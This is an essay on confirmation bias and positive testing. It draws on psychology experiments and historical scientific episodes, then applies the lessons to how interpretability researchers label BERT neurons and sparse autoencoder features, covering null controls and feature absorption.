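Psychologists had seen the preference for confirming tests as a fault largely because of a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and let them propose other triples to work out the rule. The rule was any three increasing numbers, but many people guessed "increasing by 2", tried triples such as 6, 8, 10, and became confident as they heard "yes" every time. Researchers now also give puzzles of this kind to language models.

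Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that the strategy was reasonable and the puzzle was unusual. They call the strategy positive testing, or checking cases that should have the property if the hypothesis is right. A negative test checks a case that should not have it. Whether a positive test can expose a mistake depends on how the guess relates to the true rule, as their variations on Wason's rule illustrate. In each row of the table, the guess is "increasing by 2".

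| True rule | Can a positive test expose the mistake? | Can a negative test expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers | No, every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule | Yes: 2, 4, 7 gets a "yes" |
| Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | Yes: 4, 6, 2 gets a "yes" |
| Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | No, every triple that breaks the guess also breaks the rule |

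Wason had deliberately built the case in the top row. People outside the laboratory usually don't know which row they are in, but Klayman and Ha show that they can still estimate which test is more likely to prove them wrong. Suppose the property is present in a proportion *p* of all cases, and the hypothesis predicts it in the same proportion. The number of cases that the hypothesis wrongly includes must then equal the number it wrongly leaves out. The wrongly included cases all lie among the proportion *p* that the hypothesis picks out, and the omitted ones are spread over the remaining 1 − *p*. So:

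chance that a positive test fails = chance that a negative test fails × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

When *p* is below one half, positive tests are more likely than negative tests to expose a mistake, and the difference is large for rare properties. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 passages, and a description picks out 100 passages, 60 of which the feature is active on. Checking a passage that fits the description will reveal a mistake 40% of the time. Checking one of the other 9,900 will reveal one about 0.4% of the time.

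Positive testing can also start from the property. A researcher can take passages on which the feature is active and check whether the description covers them, which in this example would expose an omission 40% of the time. The passages have to be new. If the researcher wrote the description to fit the top-activating examples, checking it against them again will reveal very little.

The argument depends on the hypothesis being about as broad as the true pattern. If the feature responds to all legal language and the researcher has called it a "contract feature", every contract will activate it and testing more contracts will never reveal the mistake. Klayman and Ha think people use positive testing as a general habit, which often works and sometimes fails badly. They do not claim that people check whether the conditions for it hold. Their analysis is about which evidence to look for, so it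 can justify running mostly positive tests but not disregarding one that fails.

### Trying to prove oneself wrong

If the habit is often sound, training people out of it could do harm. Garavan and colleagues tested this with 20 science students and a larger artificial world of 55 objects. Ten of the students were taught to generate several hypotheses and try to disprove them, and practised doing so. Then all 20 experimented for two hours. The untrained students discovered 27 of a possible 80 rules between them, and the trained students discovered 8. The difference in combined test scores was significant (P = .04), but its size is very uncertain with so few students. The training also combined two pieces of advice, so the result doesn't show which of them lowered performance.

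Garavan and colleagues suspect that the instructed students had too much to keep in mind, concentrated on disproving things instead of understanding the world, and gave contradictory results too much weight. One student correctly suspected that something surrounded a white rectangle, then tested the idea by firing from inside the invisible boundary, which has no effect on shots fired from there. After one more shot through the rectangle and one through a grey object, which had no boundary, the student dropped the idea. The student did the opposite of anchoring because the test could not distinguish between the explanations.

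A gentler way to get people to consider alternatives is to ask them for two rules instead of one, as in a version of Wason's puzzle where the experimenter called triples that fitted the rule DAX and all the others MED. Garavan and colleagues report that 60% of people then got the DAX rule on their first attempt, and that in a harder version 88% solved it, compared with 21% under the usual instructions. People still ran positive tests, but a positive test of the MED rule is also a negative test of the DAX rule. Telling people to look for disconfirmation, by contrast, led them to propose more disconfirming triples but not to solve the puzzle more often.

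Half of the students in the artificial world had a large map beside them showing the results of 25 earlier experiments. The map made no measurable difference. Most of these students stopped consulting it once they were absorbed in their own experiments, and two or three ignored it completely, although a glance would have ruled out some of their hypotheses. As in the gorilla experiment, they missed available evidence while attending to something else.

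The same students also showed some sign of anchoring. Garavan and colleagues observed that people usually abandoned a basic idea about what moved the particles only after much contrary evidence, and that a poor choice in the first minute or so often held them back for the rest of the session. One student saw a rectangle deflect a particle into the top right corner of the screen, decided that the corner was what mattered, and studied it instead of the rectangle. But these are an experimenter's impressions, and nobody assigned the first ideas at random, so students who were worse at the task may have chosen badly at the start and also done badly later.

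In an experiment by Kevin Dunbar (1993), which Garavan and colleagues describe, 20 people first learned about genes that switch other genes on, and then had to discover a mechanism in which genes switch others off. At the end, 13 still believed in a switching-on mechanism and three more kept parts of it. All of them had run experiments whose results did not fit. Those who found the answer made it their goal to explain the odd results, while the others stretched the first hypothesis to cover them, ignoring or distorting some of the evidence. Of all these experiments, this one measures resistance to a better explanation most directly, but it would need a comparison group without the misleading lesson to show how much of the failure came from the lesson and how much from the difficulty of the problem.

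In a second experiment, Dunbar added a real switching-on mechanism for people to find, and this made them more likely to discover the switching-off one as well. If they had simply been attached to their first hypothesis, confirming it should have made that discovery less likely. Dunbar argued that once people had found what they were looking for, they were free to turn to the results that did not fit. Some apparent rejection of evidence may therefore be another case of people attending to something else.

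## Martian canals, human chromosomes and the charge of the electron

Students in a two-hour experiment have little to lose by changing their minds, but scientists have sometimes held a wrong answer for decades with their reputations at stake. The canals of Mars, the number of human chromosomes and the charge of the electron are often cited as warnings. In all three cases better evidence eventually settled the question, so we can ask when it arrived, whether it could distinguish between the competing explanations, and who accepted it.

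### The canals of Mars

Even at its closest, Mars appears only about a seventieth as wide as the full moon. In 1877 Giovanni Schiaparelli, in Milan, used a 22-centimetre telescope to map a network of thin dark lines that he called *canali*, Italian for channels. In 1894 Percival Lowell, a wealthy American, founded an observatory in Arizona largely to study them. He and two colleagues made 917 drawings and sketches in under a year, and he concluded that intelligent Martians had built the canals to carry water from the polar caps.

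For some years only Schiaparelli saw the lines, but gradually other observers reported seeing them too. An article in the *Edinburgh Review* at the time said it was almost impossible to believe that Lowell's drawings were wrong, partly because different people who worked through them independently produced much the same map.

Evans and Maunder (1903), in *Experiments as to the Actuality of the "Canals" observed on Mars*, tested whether people could agree on lines that did not exist. They hung drawings of Mars in front of classes of about 20 boys, mostly aged 12 to 14, at the Royal Hospital School in Greenwich. The boys, who knew nothing about Mars or the dispute, sat 15 to 62 feet away and drew whatever they were sure they could see.

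The first drawing had dark regions and six black dots, but no lines. Five of the six boys who sat about 35 feet away drew fine straight lines between the dots, but none of the 14 who sat nearer or further away did. A later drawing had scattered dots and small winding marks like rivers, and the number of canals the boys drew again depended on how far away they sat.

| Distance from the drawing | Copies made | Canals per copy |
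|---|---|---|
| 15 feet | 2 | 2.0 |
| 17 feet | 8 | 3.3 |
| 19 feet | 5 | 3.2 |
| about 23 feet | 9 | 4.0 |
| about 25 feet | 3 | 5.0 |
| about 28 feet | 8 | 2.6 |
| about 33 feet | 9 | 1.7 |
| about 37 feet | 11 | 1.3 |

The boys saw the most canals when they were just too far away to make out the small marks, and their eyes merged the marks into lines. The boys who copied the main features best also tended to draw the most canals, so carelessness doesn't explain the lines. Agreement between the boys didn't show that a canal was real. They agreed more closely about the canals than about the broad features of the drawing, and three of them drew the same short canal, which does not seem to be on any of Schiaparelli's maps.

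This was an early null control, a test of whether a method produces a finding when there is nothing to find. Evans and Maunder also showed eleven boys a drawing that did have lines, and ten copied the lines without difficulty. People can see a line much thinner than the smallest visible dot, so Evans and Maunder argued that if Mars really had such lines, every observer would see them and there would be no controversy.

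Lowell dismissed all this as the "small boy theory". The experiment showed only that the canals could be an illusion, and looking at a drawing on a classroom wall differs from observing a planet through moving air. Better evidence came in September 1909, when Eugène Antoniadi observed Mars in very steady air with the 83-centimetre telescope at Meudon, near Paris. He saw irregular patches and mottling where smaller telescopes had shown lines. Antoniadi accepted this evidence even though he had once mapped canals himself from poorer observations. Evans and Maunder mention that one boy's imaginary canal exactly matched one on a chart Antoniadi had published in 1902.

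Lowell replied that unsteady air spoils the view through a large telescope more than through a small one. That is often true, but it allowed him to discount any large telescope that failed to show canals. He had also long been certain that the canals existed. *First photographs of the canals of Mars*, a 1906 paper from his observatory, says that the observers themselves did not need photographic proof, though it was useful for convincing everyone else. Lowell also had distinguished supporters. Three years after the schoolboy experiment, Morse (1906) dedicated *Mars and Its Mystery* to him and credited him with setting a new standard for the study of the planet.

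Lowell believed in the canals until his death in 1916. Most astronomers stopped believing in the network of straight lines in the years after Antoniadi's observations, but Earl Slipher, who had joined Lowell's observatory as a young man, defended the canals into the 1960s. A 1962 US Air Force map of Mars still showed them. In 1965 the Mariner 4 spacecraft sent back pictures that showed craters rather than canals.

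Lowell looks the most anchored of anyone in the three episodes. He had evidence that could distinguish between the explanations, and he explained it away. But he had also built an observatory and a public career on the canals, and nobody can say what he would have thought if he had first seen Mars through the Meudon telescope.

### Forty-eight chromosomes

Biologists can count chromosomes, the structures that carry a cell's genes, only while the cell is dividing. In the early 1920s Theophilus Painter of the University of Texas counted them in thin slices of human testicle, where the chromosomes were tangled and slicing had cut some of them. In 1921 he reported counts from 45 to 48 and added that the clearest cells so far had shown only 46. By 1923 he had settled on 48. Hans von Winiwarter had already published similar numbers in 1912, 47 for men and 48 for women.

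Humans have 46 chromosomes, but most biologists accepted a count of 48 for over thirty years. According to Memorial University's teaching page *Human karyotypes*, the exact number was uncertain because most cells on the early slides were at the wrong stage of division and the chromosomes were poorly separated.

Poor slides explain why the count was uncertain better than they explain why so many people agreed on 48. Overlapping chromosomes make the count too low, and chromosomes cut in two by the knife make it too high, so independent counts from such slides should vary, as Painter's first ones did. If many people nevertheless report 48, either their slides share a fault that pushes the count towards 48, or they are using the accepted number to decide which counts to trust. Biologists can easily do the second without noticing. A biologist who expects 48 may take a clear cell with 46 for one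 that has lost two chromosomes, leave it out and keep looking.

Later work with better slides helps to separate the two causes. In 1952 a technician in T. C. Hsu's laboratory accidentally washed cells in distilled water instead of salt solution. The water made the nuclei swell, which spread the chromosomes apart, according to Memorial University. Hsu had much clearer slides than Painter, but still published a count of 48. A few years later, in Sweden, Eva Hansen-Melander and two colleagues repeatedly counted 46 in liver cells from human embryos. They put the study aside because they could not find all 48.

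In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, also in Sweden, published the count of 46, which they presented cautiously. They grew lung cells from human embryos in culture, swelled them in dilute solution, halted them with the drug colchicine at the stage when chromosomes are most compact, and pressed them into a single layer that they could photograph. Later that year Charles Ford and John Hamerton, in England, confirmed the count in cells from testicles, the tissue Painter had used, and biologists soon accepted it.

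The subtitle of historian Malcolm Kottler's *From 48 to 46* (1974) names both technique and preconception, and it is hard to explain the miscount without both. Until 1952 the evidence was too poor to decide between 46 and 48, so poor slides can account for most of the delay. Deference to the accepted number probably accounts for much of the agreement on 48 in those years, and for some of the last four years of delay. Technique contributed to those four years too, because Hsu had not used colchicine and his chromosomes were less well spread than Tjio and Levan's. The clearest sign of deference is the Swedish liver study, in which the researchers found the right number but took it for a failure of their method. But once somebody published good pictures with the right count, there was very little resistance.

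### The charge of the electron

Richard Feynman thought physicists had treated the charge of the electron in a similar way. The American physicist Robert Millikan had measured it by watching charged oil drops fall through air and rise again in an electric field, but his value was slightly too low. In *Cargo Cult Science*, a graduation speech at the California Institute of Technology, Feynman (1974) said that each later measurement was a little higher than the last, until they settled at the right number. He said physicists had looked harder for reasons a result might be wrong when it was far above Millikan's value than when it was close to it.

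Millikan's error came from the viscosity of air, its resistance to flow. A drop's speed reveals its charge only if the experimenter knows how strongly the air holds it back, and the calculated charge depends on the viscosity η in this way:

charge ∝ η^(3/2)

A viscosity that is 0.4% too low therefore gives a charge that is 0.6% too low, which is about the size of Millikan's error.

In *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant*, Millikan (1913) knew that viscosity was a weak point. He averaged the best viscosity measurement from each of five methods, and each was within 0.1% of the average. Two of the measurements were new, and neither experimenter had known the other's result. Millikan set aside a group of German measurements about 1.3% higher because the tubes were too narrow for an accurate absolute value and several of the experimenters had shared a tube. If viscosity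 accounts for the whole error in the charge, Millikan's figure was closer to the truth than the German one, so he was not wrong to prefer it. But he was mistaken in thinking that the five methods agreed because they were right. He estimated that viscosity could introduce an error of at most 0.1% in the charge.

Millikan was willing to revise his first value for the electron's charge. His 1911 value was 1.631 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, and by 1913 he had lowered it to 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹, mainly because he had found a fault in his optical system. The modern value is 1.60218 × 10⁻¹⁹, so his value went from 1.8% too high to 0.6% too low.

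SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists the published values with their error bars, so anyone can check Feynman's story. The table leaves out reviews and recalculations. The last column gives each value's distance from the modern value as a multiple of that experiment's error bar.

| Year | Method | Value (10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) | Distance from modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
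| 1913 | Oil drop (Millikan) | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 | 3.4 below |
| 1917 | Oil drop (Millikan) | 1.5920 ± 0.0032 | 3.2 below |
| 1928 | X-ray | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 | 4.3 below |
| 1929 | X-ray | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 | 0.7 below |
| 1931 | X-ray | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 | 0.9 above |
| 1935 | X-ray | 1.6028 ± 0.0008 | 0.8 above |
| 1935 | X-ray | 1.6030 ± 0.0010 | 0.8 above |
| 1935 | X-ray | 1.6023 ± 0.00017 | 0.7 above |
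| 1936 | Oil drop | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 | 1.3 above |
| 1936 | Oil drop | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 | 6.4 below |
| 1937 | Electron diffraction | 1.5998 ± 0.0017 | 1.4 below |

The values on the list do not climb slowly over many years. There are none between 1917 and 1928. The first three X-ray values rise, but within only three years, and the third is already slightly too high. Later X-ray values stay about the same, and of the two oil-drop values from 1936, one is above them and the other below. The 1928 value is the best candidate for the behaviour Feynman described, because it almost exactly matches Millikan's and is more than four error bars from the true value. But it could also be an ordinary mistake by someone using a new method.

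The SciPython table includes only the papers its compiler could get hold of, and no list of published results can rule out that physicists threw out high values in the 1920s. The gap could also have arisen without bias. In an article by the American Physical Society (APS), the historian Gerald Holton says that Millikan's measurement was so precise that no experiment improved on it for a decade. Feynman gave no source for his story, and the published values don't support his version of it. But his account of how people correct their data until it looks right is plausible, and physicists now sometimes hide the result from themselves until they have finished making corrections.

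Physicists certainly deferred to Millikan. DavePhD, a contributor to the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange, quotes a 1935 review, according to which physicists in 1929 generally accepted Millikan's value as accurate to about one part in 1,000. They had even adjusted it for tiny changes in electrical units and in the accepted speed of light, which the reviewer took as a sign of Millikan's authority. By 1935 the X-ray value differed from Millikan's by more than seven parts in 1,000.

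*Introduction to the constants for nonexperts*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes the X-ray method. Physicists used X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal, and from that and the crystal's density they calculated the number of atoms in a mole, a standard amount of a substance. They then divided the electric charge needed to deposit a mole of a metal such as silver by this number to get the charge of one electron. This method did not use the viscosity of air, and its result agreed with Millikan's when physicists recalculated his with a better figure for viscosity.

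DuMond, who was a graduate student at Caltech when the controversy began, recalls in *Pilgrims' Progress in Search of the Fundamental Constants* (1965) that Millikan "held tenaciously" to his own value for the electron's charge for a long time. Millikan argued that X-rays measure the spacing between atoms only at a crystal's surface, where it might be different. DuMond and his colleagues ruled this out with a series of experiments. In 1936 Millikan called DuMond into his office and told him that the argument was incontrovertible and that he, Millikan, would have to change his value.

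This was five years after the first precise X-ray value, and anchoring may have caused part of the delay. But Millikan's objection was specific enough to test, and he dropped it when it failed. Lowell could have used his objection to large telescopes to excuse almost any failure to see canals.

### When holding on helps

Millikan had been stubborn before, when he correctly held to the idea of a smallest charge despite contrary measurements. The APS article describes his long dispute with Felix Ehrenhaft of the University of Vienna, who repeatedly reported charges on tiny metal particles that were smaller than Millikan's supposed minimum. Most physicists eventually sided with Millikan.

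The philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Karl Popper disagreed about much else, but both defended some stubbornness for this reason. Kuhn argued in the 1960s that every theory faces results that don't fit, and that scientists who took each one as a refutation would never get any detailed work done. One of his examples was the slow turning of the moon's orbit. For about sixty years the observed rate was twice what Newton's theory seemed to predict, until Alexis Clairaut showed in 1750 that the mistake was in the mathematics, not the theory. Popper, who is best known for telling scientists to try to refute their theories, also thought some dogmatism was necessary, because people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theory is. The artificial-world experiment gives this argument some support, since people who readily dropped contradicted hypotheses ended up further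 from the laws.

A second argument concerns groups. Suppose an established treatment works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. In a first trial on ten patients, there is a 17% chance that four or fewer will recover, which makes the new treatment look worse. If every doctor reads the result and goes back to the old treatment, nobody will collect the data that would reveal the mistake. If a few doctors irrationally keep believing in the new treatment, they will keep testing it, and everyone else can learn from their results.

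Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor studied this kind of situation with computer models in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024). Members of a simulated group repeatedly choose between options that succeed at different rates, share their results with their neighbours in a network, and revise their beliefs. Biased members tend to ignore results that would be unlikely if their current belief were true. Gabriel and O'Connor found that moderate bias often helps the group learn, because members test rival options for longer before settling on one. With a stronger bias, members cannot abandon bad beliefs. *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning 2* (2026), a later chapter on the same models, describes the outcome as lasting polarisation and a failure of group learning. The philosopher Uwe Peters argues more generally that a bias can damage one person's reasoning and still make the group's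 conclusions more reliable.

The benefit depends on several conditions. The first is that researchers must still respond to contrary evidence some of the time, which Millikan did and Lowell apparently did not. In the models, nobody can tell at the outset which option is better, so researchers have no safe way to be stubborn only about the right one.

For stubbornness to help a group, its stubborn members must also disagree with each other. The group then keeps testing each side's option, whereas if everyone starts with the same belief, stubbornness protects only that belief. Nearly every biologist who counted human chromosomes before 1956 expected 48, and no stubborn camp for 46 kept the Swedish liver study going. The dispute over the electron was healthier, since the physicists using X-rays had their own method and Millikan's objection gave DuMond something to test.

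Stubbornness also helps a group only if the stubborn person runs experiments that could count against their view. The models build this in, because anyone who sticks with an option keeps trying it, and each try produces evidence about whether it works. In real research, more work doesn't always produce such evidence. Lowell's team could have made another thousand drawings without learning whether the lines were real, because the eye would have merged small details into lines in every one. An interpretability researcher who supports a label by collecting more top-activating examples may have the same problem.

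Even when these conditions hold, the benefit of bias may not be robust. Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes a related model in which a community of biased scientists does better than an equivalent unbiased one, but small changes in its social structure can turn its performance from excellent to abysmal. No one has measured how biased a real research field is or compared its social structure with the models', so the models show only that bias could help a field.

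The models also tie what people work on to what they believe. People in them test only the option they think is best, so a group needs someone with a mistaken belief to keep an unpopular option alive. But a researcher can give an explanation a 13% chance of being right and still spend a year on it because nobody else is doing so. This provides variety without anchoring, as does working with several hypotheses at once, which the geologist Thomas Chamberlin proposed in 1890 that each researcher should do.

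## Naming a feature from the inputs that activate it most

Top-activating examples can resemble one another for reasons that have little to do with the neuron that picked them out, just as Lowell's drawings of Mars agreed partly because every observer's eye merged small details in the same way. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google discovered this while trying to work out what single neurons represented in BERT, an early language model (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021). Many researchers now study the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, but they still usually name a feature from the text that activates it most.

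### One neuron, three meanings

The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears meant, so the neuron seemed to represent song titles. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the same model on Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In online novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have had a clear label for the neuron and no sign that it didn't fit the others.

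To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from the Quora questions, the novels and two sets of Wikipedia text through BERT. They picked neurons at random and took the ten sentences that activated each one most. They did the same for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all 768 neurons in the layer, and also drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked in each set for a pattern, meaning any property shared by at least three sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they had been chosen by activation or at random.

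| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Average number of sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 6.8 |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 6.9 |
| By chance | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% | 5.1 |

The top-activating sentences shared a pattern far more often than sentences drawn by chance. But random directions produced patterns about 82% of the time and neurons about 80%, and the patterns were equally strong. Finding a pattern is therefore almost no evidence that a neuron is more meaningful than an arbitrary direction. With so few sets of sentences, the true rates could differ somewhat, but even if random directions produced patterns only 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be just 4:3. The pattern found for a neuron also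 depended on which collection the sentences came from, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

The 14% also counts only the random sets in which both annotators found a pattern, so it understates how easily a researcher who names neurons alone, with no second annotator to disagree, can see a pattern where there is none. Individually, the annotators found a pattern in 19 of their 58 judgements of random sets, or about a third.

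### Where the patterns came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. One is that each collection covers a narrow range of English, and BERT represents the collections so differently that a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from its activations. The sentences furthest along a given direction are therefore of a different kind in each collection. This explains why the patterns changed between collections, but not why there were patterns in the first place.

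The patterns arise mostly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The ten sentences that most activate any direction are often close neighbours, so they resemble each other whatever the direction represents. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked this by comparing the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each to its nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more than twice as much where annotators had found a pattern as where they had not. Unusual sentences add to the problem. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all the top-ten places, but the illusion persisted without them.

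The remaining cause is the annotators. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6, so annotators probably imagined some of the patterns.

Some of BERT's neurons do track something in all four collections, but reading their top ten sentences is a poor way to find out what. Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how often common words appeared at each of five levels of a neuron's activation. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation in 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. In 1.9% of pairs it did so in all four collections, far more than chance would produce across all four.

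Neuron 221 is not an example of anchoring, because the researchers corrected their early interpretations before anyone else did. A handful of sentences from one collection had suggested clear meanings for many neurons. When the team tried a second collection, the meanings changed, and they published the failure along with advice to test on several datasets.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, used an optimisation procedure to construct the input that most activated each of 924 neurons, without requiring it to be a real word. The best real word produced only about 3% of that activation. They concluded that single neurons do not represent words, and that approximating a word takes a group of roughly 250 to 450 neurons. The 3% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the constructed inputs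 never occur in ordinary text, and a neuron's response to them may have little to do with how it normally behaves.

### From neurons to sparse autoencoders

One reasonable response to these failures was to conclude that neurons were the wrong parts to name, and that each feature of a sparse autoencoder might have a single meaning. The AI company Anthropic reported in 2023 that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features, and in 2024 that they also do so for large models. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of this work, treats the claim as one of the most basic in Anthropic's interpretability research.

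The new features still needed names, and there were far too many for people to read the examples. A typical autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automatic labelling fails. Researchers therefore have a language model write the labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a common version of the procedure:

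1. Collect up to 15 passages that activate the feature most.
2. Ask a language model for a short description of what they share, such as "math expressions".
3. Give a second model the description and 100 new passages, 50 that activate the feature to varying degrees and 50 random ones that do not.
4. Score the description by how often the second model correctly guesses which passages activate the feature.

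This is better than a lone researcher naming a feature from ten sentences, because the description has to predict something new. But random passages make an easy test. If a feature responds only to contracts and the label is "legal text", the label will still score almost perfectly, since few random passages are legal texts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure with a harder test, which includes passages that activate a similar feature but not this one. The labelling model in that procedure also sees passages that activate the feature weakly or moderately. A further problem is that many features can end up with the same description, as *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) documents.

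Even a label that predicts a feature's activations may not describe its effect. Researchers often check a label by steering, which means adding some multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations and reading what the model then writes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B whose top examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. When the feature was turned up high, the disclaimers disappeared, and at a moderate setting the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead, although the label implied that the disclaimers would remain. Most of the philosophical text was not fully coherent, but a similar switch in another model did produce coherent text. A planned search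 of 50 Qwen features found no other coherent switch, so nobody knows how often labels fail in this way.

### Holes in a feature, and features that come apart

Some mistakes don't show up in top-activating examples, however many a researcher reads. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in Google's Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It activated on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", where a second feature specific to that word activated instead. Ablating the second feature largely removed the model's ability to say what letter "short" begins with. Ablating only the part of it that didn't point in the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect. The "short" feature was supplying the first-letter information in place of the general one. The paper calls this feature absorption.

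Absorption happens because training rewards an autoencoder for using few features at a time. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so the feature for "short" can also encode its first letter, and the "starts with S" feature can stay inactive on that word. Chanin and colleagues proved that this lowers the training penalty in a simple case, and they found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds made by others. Collecting more passages that activate the "starts with S" feature will never reveal the words it misses, because all of those passages will fit the label. To find the missed words, a researcher has to list words that begin with S and check which ones don't activate the feature.

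The size of the autoencoder also affects which features there are to name. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They moved features one at a time from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some features improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations by adding information it was missing. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information already in the smaller autoencoder.

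Larger autoencoders add missing features and split broad ones into finer ones, but some of their features are combinations of simpler concepts, so even a very big autoencoder might not give a complete list of basic concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate why combinations appear with colours and shapes. A small autoencoder might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so it needs only one to represent the same square. In GPT-2, a feature that seemed to mean "Einstein" could be broken down into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

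The label "Einstein" was not wrong, but we can't tell from the evidence whether the model works with Einstein as one unit or as several simpler ones, because the answer changes with the size of the autoencoder. More top-activating examples from any one autoencoder would not resolve this underdetermination. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

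### Testing the method where there is nothing to find

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis found parts of its brain whose signals appeared to track the photographs. The scanner measured so many places at once that some matched by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs null controls of the same kind, and proposes a simple one. Apply the method to the trained network, then to *B* copies with random weights, and calculate:

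p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (*B* + 1)

The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's activations. Probes on any layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 20 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, passed only in the middle layers. Probes for the locations of places passed in the final layers of another model, so the test does not reject everything. However, it is strict with only 20 copies, because the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, and a trained network misses the usual 5% threshold if even one random copy matches it. The film-review result shows that the evidence for a learned representation of sentiment was weak, but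 BERT may still have one.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of control on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many cases the labels for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones. Scores fell to about chance when they gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, so the scoring method does not give high scores to everything.

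Labels for features from random networks can be correct. A random network still turns the word "short" into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "short", and its label can be used to predict correctly when it activates. But this does not show that training created the feature. Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models that the scores did not reflect. In later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider range of words, whereas in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. They stress that their results do not show that autoencoders fail to find learned features, only that a high average score does not prove they have found them.

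Anthropic ran the right null control in its 2023 work. Heap and colleagues report that labelling scores there clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. They also saw a gap in their own smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew, so the small-model result did not carry over to larger ones.

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Their baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and came just as close on two tests of usefulness. These figures make autoencoders look worse than they are, because the baseline that matched them most closely overall was the least random one. Its feature directions started out random but could turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, which still allows a lot of learning. When they instead randomly fixed which passages activated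 each feature, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. They describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

A null control can also be too easy to pass. *PhysSAE* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, and considered testing for concepts by shuffling each concept's values across points in space and time. Every concept passed, because shuffling destroys the smoothness that any such network produces, trained or not, so untrained networks were a more useful comparison.

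Passing a fair null control still doesn't establish what a feature does, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows. The study matched each feature with the next word that was most unusually common where the feature was active, and accepted the match if the word was more than four times as common there as normal. All 16 null features failed this test. The study then took the most strongly matched features from four layers of Pythia models and ablated them on new text. If the match described the feature's role, ablating the feature should have harmed the model's prediction of that word more than its other predictions. This happened for 45% of these features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often.

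So the match was informative, but more than half the time the ablation did not support treating it as a description of what the feature does. Some of the unsupported 55% may still be correct, since an ablation can miss a real role if the test is not sensitive enough or if other parts of the network compensate. The rate of support also varied from 24% to 58% between layers, so the 45% figure can't be generalized to all features.

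### How researchers responded

In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying their basic science. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team announced that they were giving sparse autoencoder research lower priority and suggested that the field had somewhat over-invested in it.

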